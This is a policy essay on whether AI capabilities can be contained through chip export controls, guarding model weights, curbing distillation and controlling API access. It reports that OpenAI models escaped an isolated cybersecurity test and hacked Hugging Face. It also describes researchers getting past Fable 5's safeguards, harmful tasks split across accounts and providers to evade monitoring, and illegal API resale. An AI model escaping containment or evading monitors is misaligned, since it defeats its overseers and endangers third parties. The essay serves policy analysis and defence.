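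Smuggled chips cost more and come without the manufacturer's support, and a buyer who needs tens of thousands in one building has to assemble many separate consignments. Stan reports that American officials suspect Megaspeed, a Singapore company, of passing on Nvidia chips. That would be a much larger operation than the smuggling cases in court. The November 2026 rule also requires licences for exports to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, which officials consider likely transit points. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if the exporters file monthly reports. A licence identifies the first buyer but does not stop that buyer from reselling. Checking where a chip is after the first sale requires inspectors or a chip that can report its own location.

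### Chinese chips

China can also make its own chips. Without ASML's best machines, the Chinese manufacturer SMIC has to print the finest circuits in several passes with older equipment, which takes longer and spoils more chips. High-bandwidth memory is another obstacle, and *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) calls it "the bottleneck". The controls on memory therefore restrict Huawei even when it has enough processors, including those it got from TSMC through shell companies.

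Jeffrey Kessler, who then ran the Bureau of Industry and Security, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. Its best chip, the Ascend 910C, has about four-fifths of an H100's processing power, so that output would have equalled at most about 160,000 H100s. That year the American company xAI was running about 200,000 Nvidia chips at a single site in Memphis. The Council on Foreign Relations projected that Huawei would produce about 5 percent of Nvidia's total computing power in 2025 and only 2 percent in 2027, because Nvidia's chips were improving faster. Its paper argues for keeping the controls, but the physical constraints it describes do not depend on that view.

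Huawei can partly compensate by connecting more of its weaker chips into one system, as a buyer of H20s can. This wastes electricity, but the waste is tolerable because electricity is more plentiful in China than in many American data-centre regions. The approach is still limited by how many chips Huawei can make. The controls also guarantee Huawei customers, because Chinese developers who would have preferred Nvidia now have a reason to adapt their software to Huawei's chips. That change may outlast any particular rule.

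### Training across many sites

A developer could also combine groups of chips in different places, each too small to attract attention. Slow communication between the groups makes this difficult. In ordinary training, each group works on its own batch of examples and calculates how the model's weights should change. The groups must then average their results before the next step, or their copies of the model diverge. For a model with 10 billion parameters, stored at 32 bits each, every group has to send 40 gigabytes per step. An H100's fast links could carry that to a neighbouring chip in a fraction of a second, but an internet connection of one gigabit per second would take 320 seconds. If the calculation for one step takes 30 seconds, the chips would sit idle for more than 90 percent of the time.

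The solution is to average less often. Each site trains its own complete copy for perhaps 100 steps before it exchanges the accumulated changes with the others. In the same example, the chips then calculate for 3,000 seconds and wait for 320, so they are busy 90 percent of the time. Rounding the changes to 8 bits cuts the wait to 80 seconds. Arthur Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind showed in 2023 that eight groups of chips could match ordinary training with 500 times less communication, though on models of at most 400 million parameters. However, the copies drift further apart the longer they go between exchanges. Every site also needs enough chips to hold the whole model, which becomes expensive as models grow.

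Prime Intellect, an American startup, used this approach in 2024 to train INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, on one trillion tokens. It used machines on three continents, with up to 14 servers of eight H100s working at once. By the Commission's formula, the training took 6 × 10²² FLOP. Covenant-72B, which its developers described in March 2026 as the largest run of its kind over the internet, has 72 billion parameters and was trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens, using roughly 5 × 10²³ FLOP. That is a twentieth of the EU's threshold and about a two-hundredth of 10²⁶, which the largest frontier runs exceed. Epoch AI estimated in late 2025 that such distributed runs had grown about twentyfold a year since 2020, far faster than frontier runs, but were still about a thousand times smaller than them. Closing that gap would take years even if both trends held.

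A company that owns the network between its sites can train a frontier-scale model across them, as Google did in 2023 when it trained its first Gemini Ultra model across several data centres. A government that watches for a single enormous building could miss such a run. The method matters less to a government that counts chips, because dividing a run among twenty sites does not reduce the total arithmetic. A Chinese developer with 5,000 H100s in scattered places could use them together more easily, but would still have only 5,000 H100s. The method threatens the November 2026 rule more directly, since that rule measures compute by data centre. A customer with good enough software could spread a run across unrelated providers that each stay under 12 million TPP.

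### What the controls have done

The United States held about three-quarters of the computing power in the large AI clusters that Epoch AI had identified by May 2025, and China about 15 percent. Epoch's data covered only a minority of the world's clusters, and Chinese companies have reasons to conceal theirs, so China's true share may have been higher. Chip controls do not explain the whole difference, because American companies also spent far more on data centres.

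Chinese developers have said that a shortage of computing power holds them back. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in 2024 that money had never been the company's problem, but the embargo on advanced chips was. In its December 2025 report on V3.2, DeepSeek attributed the model's narrower knowledge of the world to having less training compute than leading closed models. Justin Lin, then head of Alibaba's Qwen models, said in January 2026 that meeting customers' demand used most of his team's computing power, whereas OpenAI could devote a great deal to research. He put the chance that a Chinese company would overtake the leading American ones within three to five years at 20 percent or less. Developers who want looser controls might exaggerate, but DeepSeek gave its account in a technical report to explain its own model's shortcomings.

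The gap between the models themselves is smaller. Epoch estimated in early 2026 that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by about seven months on average since 2023.

Defenders of the controls have a good argument based on quantity. China cannot make enough chips, smuggling cannot easily fill a frontier data centre, and the people building Chinese models say they lack compute. Besides limiting training, a shortage means a country can run fewer copies of a model, serve fewer users and try fewer experiments, and benchmark scores don't measure these effects. Chinese companies turned to suitcases of hard drives and rented servers because they could not buy what they wanted at home. Defenders can add that the controls have never had a fair test, since the H800 and then the H20 remained legal for months or years and some of DeepSeek's best-known work used those chips.

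Critics can answer that the controls work this way in practice. Every definition of a restricted chip so far has still allowed the sale of a useful one, and Washington has reopened the trade when it wanted something in return. Chinese models have not fallen steadily further behind despite the chip shortage. A seven-month lag is short if the aim is to keep a particular dangerous ability out of a rival's military, and distillation lets Chinese developers learn from models trained on American compute. Meanwhile, the restrictions have given Huawei a protected market and Beijing a reason to finance a complete domestic supply chain. If that effort succeeds, the controls will have helped China stop depending on the chips that the United States can restrict.

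The evidence favours the defenders' claim that the controls limit how much compute China has, and the critics' claim that China can still reach a given level of ability. Nobody can observe how far behind Chinese models would be without the controls. Better chips might have closed the gap by now or changed little. One test will come after 17 February 2027, the deadline for overseas data centres to get their licences. Unnamed sources told The Business Times in November 2026 that the Chinese developer Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses remote access to Nvidia chips entirely.

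## Can a capability be contained by guarding a model's weights?

Chip controls apply before a model exists. Once training ends, a regulator looking for the AI equivalent of a firearm's receiver would probably choose the file of weights, because every working copy of the model needs it and a careful developer knows which machines hold it. Thieves would also want this file most. Toner (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, reports a widely held view that the weights are the intellectual property leading AI companies most need to protect. Toner runs a technology policy centre at Georgetown University and used to sit on OpenAI's board.

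Model weights are much easier to copy than firearm receivers. A factory or a home gunsmith has to make each receiver, and police can seize it. Toner puts the weights of a leading model at several terabytes. A three-terabyte file fits on an ordinary hard drive and takes less than seven hours to transfer over a one-gigabit internet connection. The original stays where it was, so the owner may not notice a theft. Leaks are also hard to undo. In 2023, Meta gave the weights of its first Llama model to approved researchers, and about a week later somebody posted them online for anyone to download.

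A thief who steals a large model's weights still needs the hardware to run them. Three terabytes of weights would fill the memory of nearly 40 of Nvidia's H100 chips, so a thief without a data centre would struggle to use them. Chip controls therefore give some protection to the largest models even after a theft, but little to smaller models, some of which run on a single computer.

### The export rule and its withdrawal

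The US government tried to control weights directly in January 2025. *Behind the "Chinese Model Reference Line" Rumor*, a 2026 analysis of American AI policy, describes how the Commerce Department created an export category, 4E091, for the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. An American company would have needed a licence to send these weights to many foreign destinations. The rule did not cover open weights, and it let foreign customers keep using closed models through an API.

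These limits followed from existing law as well as from policy. American export regulations have long excluded much information and software that is already public, which is one reason officials found it easier to regulate private transfers than publication. Oddly, a company needed permission to send its weights to one customer abroad but not to release them to everyone. The exemption made little practical difference at the time, because Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, among the largest open models then available, was trained with well under half the compute at which the controls began.

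In May 2025, before companies had to comply, the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the rule. Freethink's *Governing AGI* describes the wider framework, which also covered chips, as rescinded. The rule therefore provides no evidence about whether requiring licences would have kept weights from spreading. A licence also restricts only people who apply for one, which a hacker would not do.

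No general control on weights has replaced it. In June 2026 President Trump signed an order under which the government tests models for advanced cyber abilities, and developers may give it up to 30 days' early access. The arrangement is voluntary, and the order expressly does not authorise mandatory licensing. That month's directive on foreigners' access to two Anthropic models concerned use of the models through the company's service.

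### How well do developers protect the file?

The usual starting point is *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Sella Nevo and colleagues at the research organisation RAND. It identifies 38 ways to steal weights, from bribing an employee to breaking into the building, and defines five security levels, each based on the attackers it should stop.

| Security level | Attackers it should stop | Rough scale of the attack |
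|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | Routine operations by leading state agencies | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the strongest state agencies | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

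RAND concluded that no company could reach level 5 at the time, and that reaching it would probably require help from national security agencies. In April 2026, Toner summarized RAND as finding that companies could make many improvements immediately, but that defending against stronger attackers would require long-term investment.

When Anthropic raised its security standard for a new model in May 2025, it said it had begun to limit how fast data could leave the systems that hold the weights. This helps because the file is so large that, at one megabyte per second, a thief would need about 35 days to remove three terabytes, which gives staff time to notice. But Anthropic did not claim that the standard would stop sophisticated insiders or state-backed hackers who targeted the company specifically. Those attackers are at the top of RAND's scale and are the ones a government would most want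 to keep away from a frontier model.

Toner lists several thefts from AI companies, including one in 2023 in which an intruder took technical secrets from OpenAI's internal messaging. In January 2026, a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of taking confidential files largely about AI chips. In April 2026, hackers took four terabytes of data from Mercor, a training-data supplier. None of these cases involved the weights of a leading model, but that is mildly reassuring at best, because a state that had stolen a model would have good reason to keep quiet.

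RAND defined its levels by teams of human attackers, but the threat may now also come from the models themselves. Hansen (2026) writes in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* that in July 2026 OpenAI's own models broke out of an isolated cybersecurity test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. The models had also compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure. Nobody has reported that they copied any weights, but security designed against outside attackers is poorly suited to a model that already runs on the developer's machines.

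### What open models leave to guard

Perfect security for a model's weights would protect only the abilities that people cannot already get by downloading an open model. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the best open models were about a year behind the best closed ones. In October 2025, using a broader index of benchmarks, it put the average lag since 2023 at about three months. Chinese models, which include most of the strongest open ones, lag American models by seven months. These figures come from different methods and comparisons, so they do not show a trend, but the lag is about a year or less in each.

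If open models match today's best closed model in seven months, guarding that model's weights delays the spread of its abilities by about seven months. A government could use the time to patch software or prepare defences against a biological attack, but it could not treat the abilities as permanently contained. Once an open model is released, the developer can't withdraw it or force users to keep its safety training.

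Benchmarks probably understate the gap between open models and the best closed ones. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, an essay by the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, says that Chinese labs' approach to benchmarks makes their models look somewhat closer to the frontier than they are. Public rankings also cover mainly models that outsiders can test. Anthropic offers its Mythos 5 model only to selected partners, so the gap may be wider than the rankings suggest.

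The Washington Post reported in July 2026, citing one anonymous source, that the government and AI companies were discussing a simpler release process for American open models that were no more capable than Chinese ones. No official text has appeared. The idea makes some sense because withholding what is already available elsewhere reduces risk very little, but an American copy could still be more reliable or easier to use for harm.

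### How distillation works

Even if a company guards its weights perfectly, others can copy some of the model's capability by training another model on the answers the company sells. In this method, called distillation, a student model learns from the outputs of a stronger teacher model. Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean named the method in 2015, when they were trying to compress large models into ones that were cheaper to run.

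A language model gives every possible next token a score, z, and turns the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) ÷ Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

T is the temperature. At T = 1, suppose the teacher gives three candidate tokens probabilities of 70, 20 and 10 percent. At T = 2, they become 52, 28 and 20 percent. A higher temperature makes the teacher's view of the less likely answers easier to learn from. In its now common form, the student's training objective is to minimise

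L = (1 − α) × H(y, q₁) + α × T² × KL(p_T ‖ q_T)

The first term, H, measures how badly the student (q) predicts the correct answer y. The second term contains KL(p ‖ q) = Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ / qᵢ), which measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's (p) and is zero when they match. The developer chooses α, the weight given to imitating the teacher, and T² keeps the second term's influence steady when the temperature changes.

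The 2015 experiment used handwritten digits. On 10,000 test images, a large network made 67 errors and a smaller one, trained normally, made 146. The small network made 74 when trained on the large network's probabilities. Hinton and colleagues then removed every image of a 3 from the small network's training material. After they corrected one setting, it still recognised 98.6 percent of the 3s in the test, because it had learned what a 3 looks like from the large network's probabilities for images of other digits.

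An API customer usually can't do this, because the provider does not reveal the full probabilities. Lambert explains that what people now call distillation is closer to making synthetic training data. The customer collects the teacher's answers and trains the student to predict them, token by token:

L = − Σ log q(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

Here x is the question and yₜ is the t-th token of the teacher's answer. If the customer asked the same question thousands of times, the frequencies of the answers would approach the teacher's probabilities, so the student has the same target in principle. But at each position, an answer shows only the chosen token, while the original method would show the probabilities of all possible tokens.

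### What students learn

Early attempts to copy language models cheaply were discouraging. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Arnav Gudibande and colleagues trained models of up to 13 billion parameters on as much as 150 million tokens of ChatGPT's output. The models learned ChatGPT's style much better than its abilities. Human raters thought their answers were about as good as ChatGPT's, but tests showed that the models had closed little or none of the gap on tasks that the training examples did not cover well.

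Reasoning models changed what others can copy without the weights, because their output includes the steps that lead to an answer. In *s1* (2025), Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B on 1,000 questions with reasoning from a Google Gemini model. DeepSeek trained a model of the same family on 800,000 examples from its own R1 and, for comparison, trained the same base model by reinforcement learning without a teacher. The table gives the percentage of questions each model answered correctly.

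| Model | Examples from a teacher | AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | MATH-500 | GPQA (graduate-level science) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, before distillation | None | 26.7 | 84.0 | 49.0 |
| Qwen 32B, reinforcement learning only | None | 47.0 | 91.6 | 55.0 |
| s1, taught by Gemini | 1,000 | 56.7 | 93.0 | 59.6 |
| Qwen 32B, taught by R1 | 800,000 | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1, the teacher | – | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 |

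Distillation worked better than the student's own practice at this size. R1's student closed about 86 percent of the gap to its teacher in competition mathematics but only 58 percent in science, where a model needs more stored knowledge. DeepSeek also used the same 800,000 examples to teach a much smaller model of 1.5 billion parameters. It scored 33.8 percent on the science test, where guessing among four answers would give 25. AIME has 30 questions, so each answer is worth more than three percentage points. Part of the s1 result came from making the student reason for longer, and it scored 50 without this.

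Muennighoff and colleagues ran their distillation on 16 H100s for 26 minutes, which is about 1.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP at the Commission's assumed utilisation of 50 percent. Alibaba had trained its Qwen2.5 models on up to 18 trillion tokens, which by the Commission's other formula comes to as much as 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP for the 32-billion-parameter version. The distillation therefore took less than a two-hundred-thousandth of the compute used to train the base model. It succeeded because Alibaba had already done that training and published the weights free of charge. A small team can combine one company's open weights with answers from another company's model, though the result so far has been a good small model that trails the most capable ones.

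### The campaigns of 2026

In a February 2026 memo quoted by The News, OpenAI told a House committee that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect the outputs of American models for distillation. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), published later that month, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of generating over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek.

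A second disclosure in September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), reported much larger campaigns. The periods differ, so the last column gives a daily average.

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Period in 2026 | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | 23 million | May to July | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
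| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |

Anthropic says Alibaba used the material to train three generations of its Qwen models. It also says Moonshot and DeepSeek forwarded their customers' requests to Claude, without telling the customers, and kept the answers for training.

The number of exchanges is a rough measure of what a student model could learn. Lambert estimated that the February campaigns yielded 150 to 400 billion tokens, assuming 10,000 to 25,000 per exchange. He had helped train Olmo 3, an open American model, with a comparable set of 20 billion tokens. On the same assumption, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would yield 1.5 to 3.8 trillion tokens, between a tenth and a quarter of the text on which DeepSeek trained V3. The amount of new training material is probably smaller. For example, most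 of the exchanges that Anthropic traced to Zhipu over ten days in June served to clean up reasoning that Zhipu had already collected.

Anthropic has an interest in how people read these numbers. It competes with the accused companies and supports chip controls, and it argues that their progress looks like a failure of those controls only because nobody could see the distillation. But Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) reports that in September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA jointly made the same accusation against DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. The agencies thought the Chinese government was probably aware. Chinese publications also support the general picture. A Reuters review of more than 300 documents, in AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals*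 (2026), found that distillation of American models had spread from academic experiments to mainstream industrial use. An earlier Reuters review, in AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026), found military researchers distilling American models too.

### Replies from Beijing and measures in Washington

DeepSeek did not immediately answer Reuters about OpenAI's memo, nor did Alibaba about Anthropic's report, according to Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026). China's commerce ministry has replied for them, calling the accusations groundless in Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). It described distillation as a common, neutral technique, said American companies had distilled Chinese models too, and promised countermeasures if Washington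 acted against Chinese firms.

The ministry is right about distillation. Google, for instance, distils its Gemini Flash models from larger ones, and academics distil commercial models for research. Distillation is legal in itself, and the American companies' complaint rests largely on their terms of service, which restrict using outputs to train competing models. It remains unsettled whether large-scale extraction is also theft of trade secrets. The ministry didn't address the fraudulent accounts in its reply, and they are a separate matter.

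The US government has mostly responded to distillation with warnings. In April 2026 the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused foreign entities, principally in China, of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" and promised to share information with the companies. The State Department asked its diplomats to raise the matter abroad, TechRadar reports. In *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, Uren (2026) doubted that any of this would worry Chinese labs. By mid-October the government had not put any company on the Entity List over distillation, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026). Foreign organisations on that list need a licence to buy controlled American goods. A House bill against the theft of AI models was still pending in November.

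The proposed defence budget law for 2027 goes further, though only for the Defense Department's own purchases. It would bar listed Chinese models and also "derivative models", whose weights or training outputs come substantially from a listed model through distillation, fine-tuning or merging. Like ATF's rule on unfinished receivers, the clause would cover a regulated item in other forms, and officials would have to judge what counts as "substantially", as they do with "readily". The clause would be harder to apply than ATF's rule, because an inspector can look at a partly machined block of metal but cannot reliably tell from a student model's weights which teacher model supplied its training examples.

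### How much frontier ability does distillation transfer?

Accounts differ on how much distillation has helped Chinese models catch up. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work said it was one factor among several, alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Toner thinks it is unlikely to be the primary cause, but adds that public information does not settle how large its role is. Kratsios, who had reason to stress the damage, said the copies do not match the full abilities of American models (Washington Examiner, *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology*, 2026).

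Published experiments suggest that a student readily learns ways of working, such as breaking a problem into steps, checking an answer or using a software tool. Anthropic reports that the benefit can spread beyond the subjects of the harvested exchanges. In its research, a student taught by a frontier model came closer to dangerous biological and cyber abilities even when the examples contained little about either. Anthropic published no scores with this finding, but Hinton's student, which recognised a digit it had never seen, shows how it could happen. A company therefore can't fully contain a dangerous ability by refusing questions about it while selling good answers on everything else.

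Student models gain much less in breadth of knowledge, which depends on their own size and pre-training. Developers at the frontier also need reinforcement learning. Lambert points out that the student has to generate its own attempts at the problems, which takes most of the compute. Teacher answers can't replace these attempts, and answers from the wrong teacher sometimes make a student worse. Distillation saves a follower much of the work of creating examples and discovering what a good answer looks like. The follower still needs a large base model and the reinforcement learning that turns it into a leading one, both of which depend on chips.

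A distilled model can still overtake the model it learned from. Lambert notes that Anthropic's mid-sized Claude Sonnet was for a time ahead of the larger Opus models, helped by good internal distillation from them. A company that distils an American model and then does its own research could therefore overtake it, though it would need to contribute something the original model lacked.

Lambert wrote in February that the DeepSeek campaign of 150,000 exchanges would have a negligible effect and that distillation was not crucial to Chinese labs. The first claim was sound, but by July DeepSeek was collecting about 80 times as much in two weeks. Recent defences offer a better test of the second claim. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (October 2026) reports early evidence that distillers harvested around 90 to 99 percent less data.

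Six weeks later, The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reported that Z.ai had missed its November target for a new flagship, GLM-5.5. An unnamed source attributed the delay partly to better safeguards against distillation and expected the new American limits on renting chips to push the release into 2027. This is consistent with Z.ai needing both another model to distill from and its own compute. Z.ai still released a smaller upgrade, GLM-5.4, in the same week, and said that a new design let it match models about three times its size. One source's account of one delayed model isn't enough to separate the effects of distillation, chips and engineering, and a company may prefer to blame a delay on US policy.

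A developer could end distillation by keeping a model off the market. Anthropic had seen no distillation attempts against Mythos 5, which is closed to the general public. Lambert expects no leading company to stop selling API access soon, because it is too important to the business, so most frontier models will keep producing training material for anyone who can get an account.

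## Does control of access through an API hold when use is spread out?

A licensed gun dealer runs one background check, at the sale, and has no power over the gun afterwards. A company that sells access to an AI model through an API keeps the model, so every request goes through a system that the company or its partner runs. The company can refuse a request, record it, limit the customer's use, and close the account, but it cannot take back an answer it has already given.

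### What providers do now

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes how refusal works for Fable 5, which the company released to the public on 9 June 2026. Smaller AI systems, called classifiers, examine each exchange for work that could help a cyberattack. When a classifier blocks a request, the user gets a notice and an older model, Opus 4.8, answers instead. Anthropic set the classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, so that a trick that gets slightly past them will usually reach only harmless material. Many customers complained that the safeguards were too broad.

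Anthropic offers Mythos 5, which has the same underlying model as Fable 5 but fewer safeguards, only to organisations it has vetted. eWeek's *Anthropic Releases Claude ‘Fable 5’ Publicly, Keeps Mythos 5 for Select Partners* put the group at roughly 200 organisations in more than 15 countries in early June. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* promised similar special access for biology researchers. It acknowledged that Fable 5 still passed requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to another model, which made it unusable for professional drug development.

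For some uses, Anthropic also asks customers to prove who they are. The customer supplies an identity document and a selfie, and a contractor, Persona, holds both. Anthropic does not accept photocopies, digital licences or student cards, according to its help page *Identity verification*.

OpenAI publishes a list of supported countries and warns that anyone who connects from elsewhere may lose their account, according to an essay by Okhodjaev on Substack. Russia and Belarus are not on the list. In mid-2024 OpenAI tightened enforcement against traffic from unsupported countries, including China, Iran and North Korea.

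An account reveals little about the person using it. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* points out that ordinary registration does not ask for nationality and that users can easily disguise their location. This became a practical problem for Anthropic in June 2026.

### The June directive and its legal basis

On 12 June, three days after the release, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). A gun dealer can check a federal database to see whether a buyer is barred, but Anthropic had no such check for nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone.

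Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had signed the order, which cited two powers, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department set interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations lets the department's Bureau of Industry and Security tell a company that it needs a licence for a particular export if the bureau sees an unacceptable risk that the item will reach military intelligence in certain countries, such as China and Russia. The bureau sends this notice, known as an "is informed" letter, privately to one company, without the public procedure that a general rule would go through.

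It is legally unclear whether a company exports anything when it answers a prompt. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* sets out the rule on "deemed exports", under which releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreigner in the United States counts as sending it to that person's country. The bureau explained in 2016 that the mere possibility of access is not a release, because it does not reveal the technology. An API user never sees the model's weights or code. Mayer Brown adds that three of the bureau's opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, put remote use of cloud software outside export control. Congress was also considering a bill to give the bureau power over remote access, which suggests that some legislators thought the bureau had none. The military-intelligence provision also fits poorly, since the order applied to foreigners from every country.

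In Lawfare, the law professor Alan Rozenshtein called the legal framework at least "facially plausible". Commerce could argue that access amounts to release because customers can copy a model's abilities through distillation. The Harvard essay replies that people can also reverse-engineer a finished computer program, yet the regulations do not treat giving one to a foreigner in the United States as an export. This reply is less convincing after the distillation campaigns of 2026, which collected millions of answers. But the distillation argument would justify limiting how much a customer can extract, not cutting off a Canadian engineer who asks twenty questions.

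The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had got Fable 5 to find software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Members of Congress criticised the government's process. In a letter of 18 June, four House members from both parties asked whether other models had the same ability and whether the department had judged them all by one standard (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). Jeffrey Kessler, who ran the bureau, told a House committee in July that such letters from the bureau did not need the review by other departments that licence applications get. He also said companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" (S&P Global, 2026).

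On 26 June Lutnick relaxed the order to let named organisations use Mythos 5 without a licence, but he reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to the letter quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models. A customer with employees in Canada had sued a week earlier, and the withdrawal left unsettled what counts as an export.

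OpenAI went through a similar episode without an order. Okhodjaev recounts that at the government's request the company first released GPT-5.6 to about twenty vetted organisations, whose names it had shared with officials, and opened it to everyone on 9 July. The White House said it had given no approval and that companies needed none. For about two weeks, officials were involved in deciding who could use an American company's newest model, under no published rule. This is possible only with a service. Congress could not have suspended every AR-15 in the country for eighteen days by writing to Colt, because a manufacturer can't disable rifles it has already sold.

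### Who can see what

A request may pass through several companies before it reaches a model. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warned businesses that their staff might be using the suspended models indirectly, through sales software, coding tools or automated agents that call the API. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also offer Anthropic's models through their cloud services.

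Researchers have found that people can split harmful work into requests that each look harmless. Noticing the pattern requires putting the requests back together, but each party holds different pieces.

| | Use divided among accounts | Use divided among AI firms | Use divided among countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Requests from every account, but not who is behind each one | Only requests to its own models | Where each connection appears to come from |
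| Reseller | Its own customers, and often their requests | Requests to every provider whose models it resells | Its customers' payment details, perhaps held abroad |
| Cloud host | The accounts it bills and how much they use | Only the models it hosts | Billing addresses and the data centres in use |
| Government | What companies report or the law makes them hand over | Reports from several firms, if all of them report | Companies in its jurisdiction, and others only with foreign help |

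A provider can see less of how its model is used when a cloud host serves it, depending on the contract between them. A reseller that handles several companies' models may see more of a task split across those models than any one provider can. But it has little commercial reason to look for such tasks, and if its business is illegal, it has good reason to avoid looking.

Use spread across accounts is the easiest case for a provider to handle, because the provider holds all the records. The distillation campaigns that Anthropic disclosed in February 2026 averaged roughly 670 exchanges per fraudulent account. A busy programmer could send that many, so a limit on each account would have done little. Anthropic found the campaigns by linking the accounts.

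Linking accounts works best against users who need many answers. A company that wants to train a model on Claude's answers must collect hundreds of thousands of them, and its accounts will tend to behave alike. Someone who needs good answers to a few dozen questions leaves much less activity to link. Anthropic's early success in reducing the number of answers distillers collect is therefore weak evidence that it would catch a small group planning one attack.

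Account checks also share a weakness with background checks, since both examine the buyer, who may not be the user. A buyer can pass a background check on behalf of someone else, as prosecutors alleged in *Rowold*. R Street notes that nothing in the June directive stopped an American from putting questions to Fable 5 and passing the answers to a foreigner.

### Resold access

A black market in access further weakens control through an API. *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026), a post published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre on 24 November, reports a marked rise in AI-assisted cyberattacks since September. Attackers were using automated hacking software, much of it written for security testing, with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers" (the agency, quoted in Martin, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*, 2026). The best-known of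 these programs, Artex, was reportedly used in an attack on the European Commission in October, and the FBI has warned that both criminals and state-sponsored groups use it.

When someone illegally resells API access, the provider sees the reseller's accounts, with many people's requests mixed together, and knows nothing about the customers behind them. If it closes one account, the reseller can move its customers to another. The customers may not know whose model they are using, as Anthropic says happened to users of Moonshot and DeepSeek.

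The agency's report covers both resold access and downloaded models. A provider can find and ban resellers, which raises their costs and interrupts their customers' work, but nobody can ban a model that an attacker has already downloaded. The agency also offered some reassurance. It found that the weaknesses attackers exploited were already known, and that the automated tools are noisy enough for an alert victim to detect. It credited the tools mainly with speed, persistence and low cost, which a provider's usage limits and account bans are supposed to take away.

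### Closer checks and their costs

Providers could judge a customer's whole history instead of one request at a time. Anthropic took a step in this direction with Fable 5 by requiring 30-day retention of customer data, so that it could study how people got round the safeguards. It admitted that the policy "carries real costs for us with customers". A hospital or law firm may refuse to use a service that stores its questions, and a store of sensitive questions is a target for thieves.

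False alarms are the larger problem, because serious misuse is rare. Suppose a provider has 100 million accounts, of which 1,000 belong to people planning serious harm. A monitoring system that catches 99 percent of them and wrongly flags one honest account in a thousand would flag 990 dangerous accounts and about 100,000 innocent ones. The provider could have staff review every flagged account, which is expensive and means that people read private conversations, or it could close the accounts automatically and punish many innocent customers. Anthropic made a similar tradeoff in June. Its new classifier blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 percent of the time, but it also interrupts routine coding and debugging more often.

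Sharing information between firms would help when a user divides work among several of them. Anthropic is working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners to draft a common scale for the severity of "jailbreaks", methods of getting past a model's safeguards. The draft scores each method on how much ability it unlocks, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily others can find it. Anthropic has also promised to tell the government quickly about significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse.

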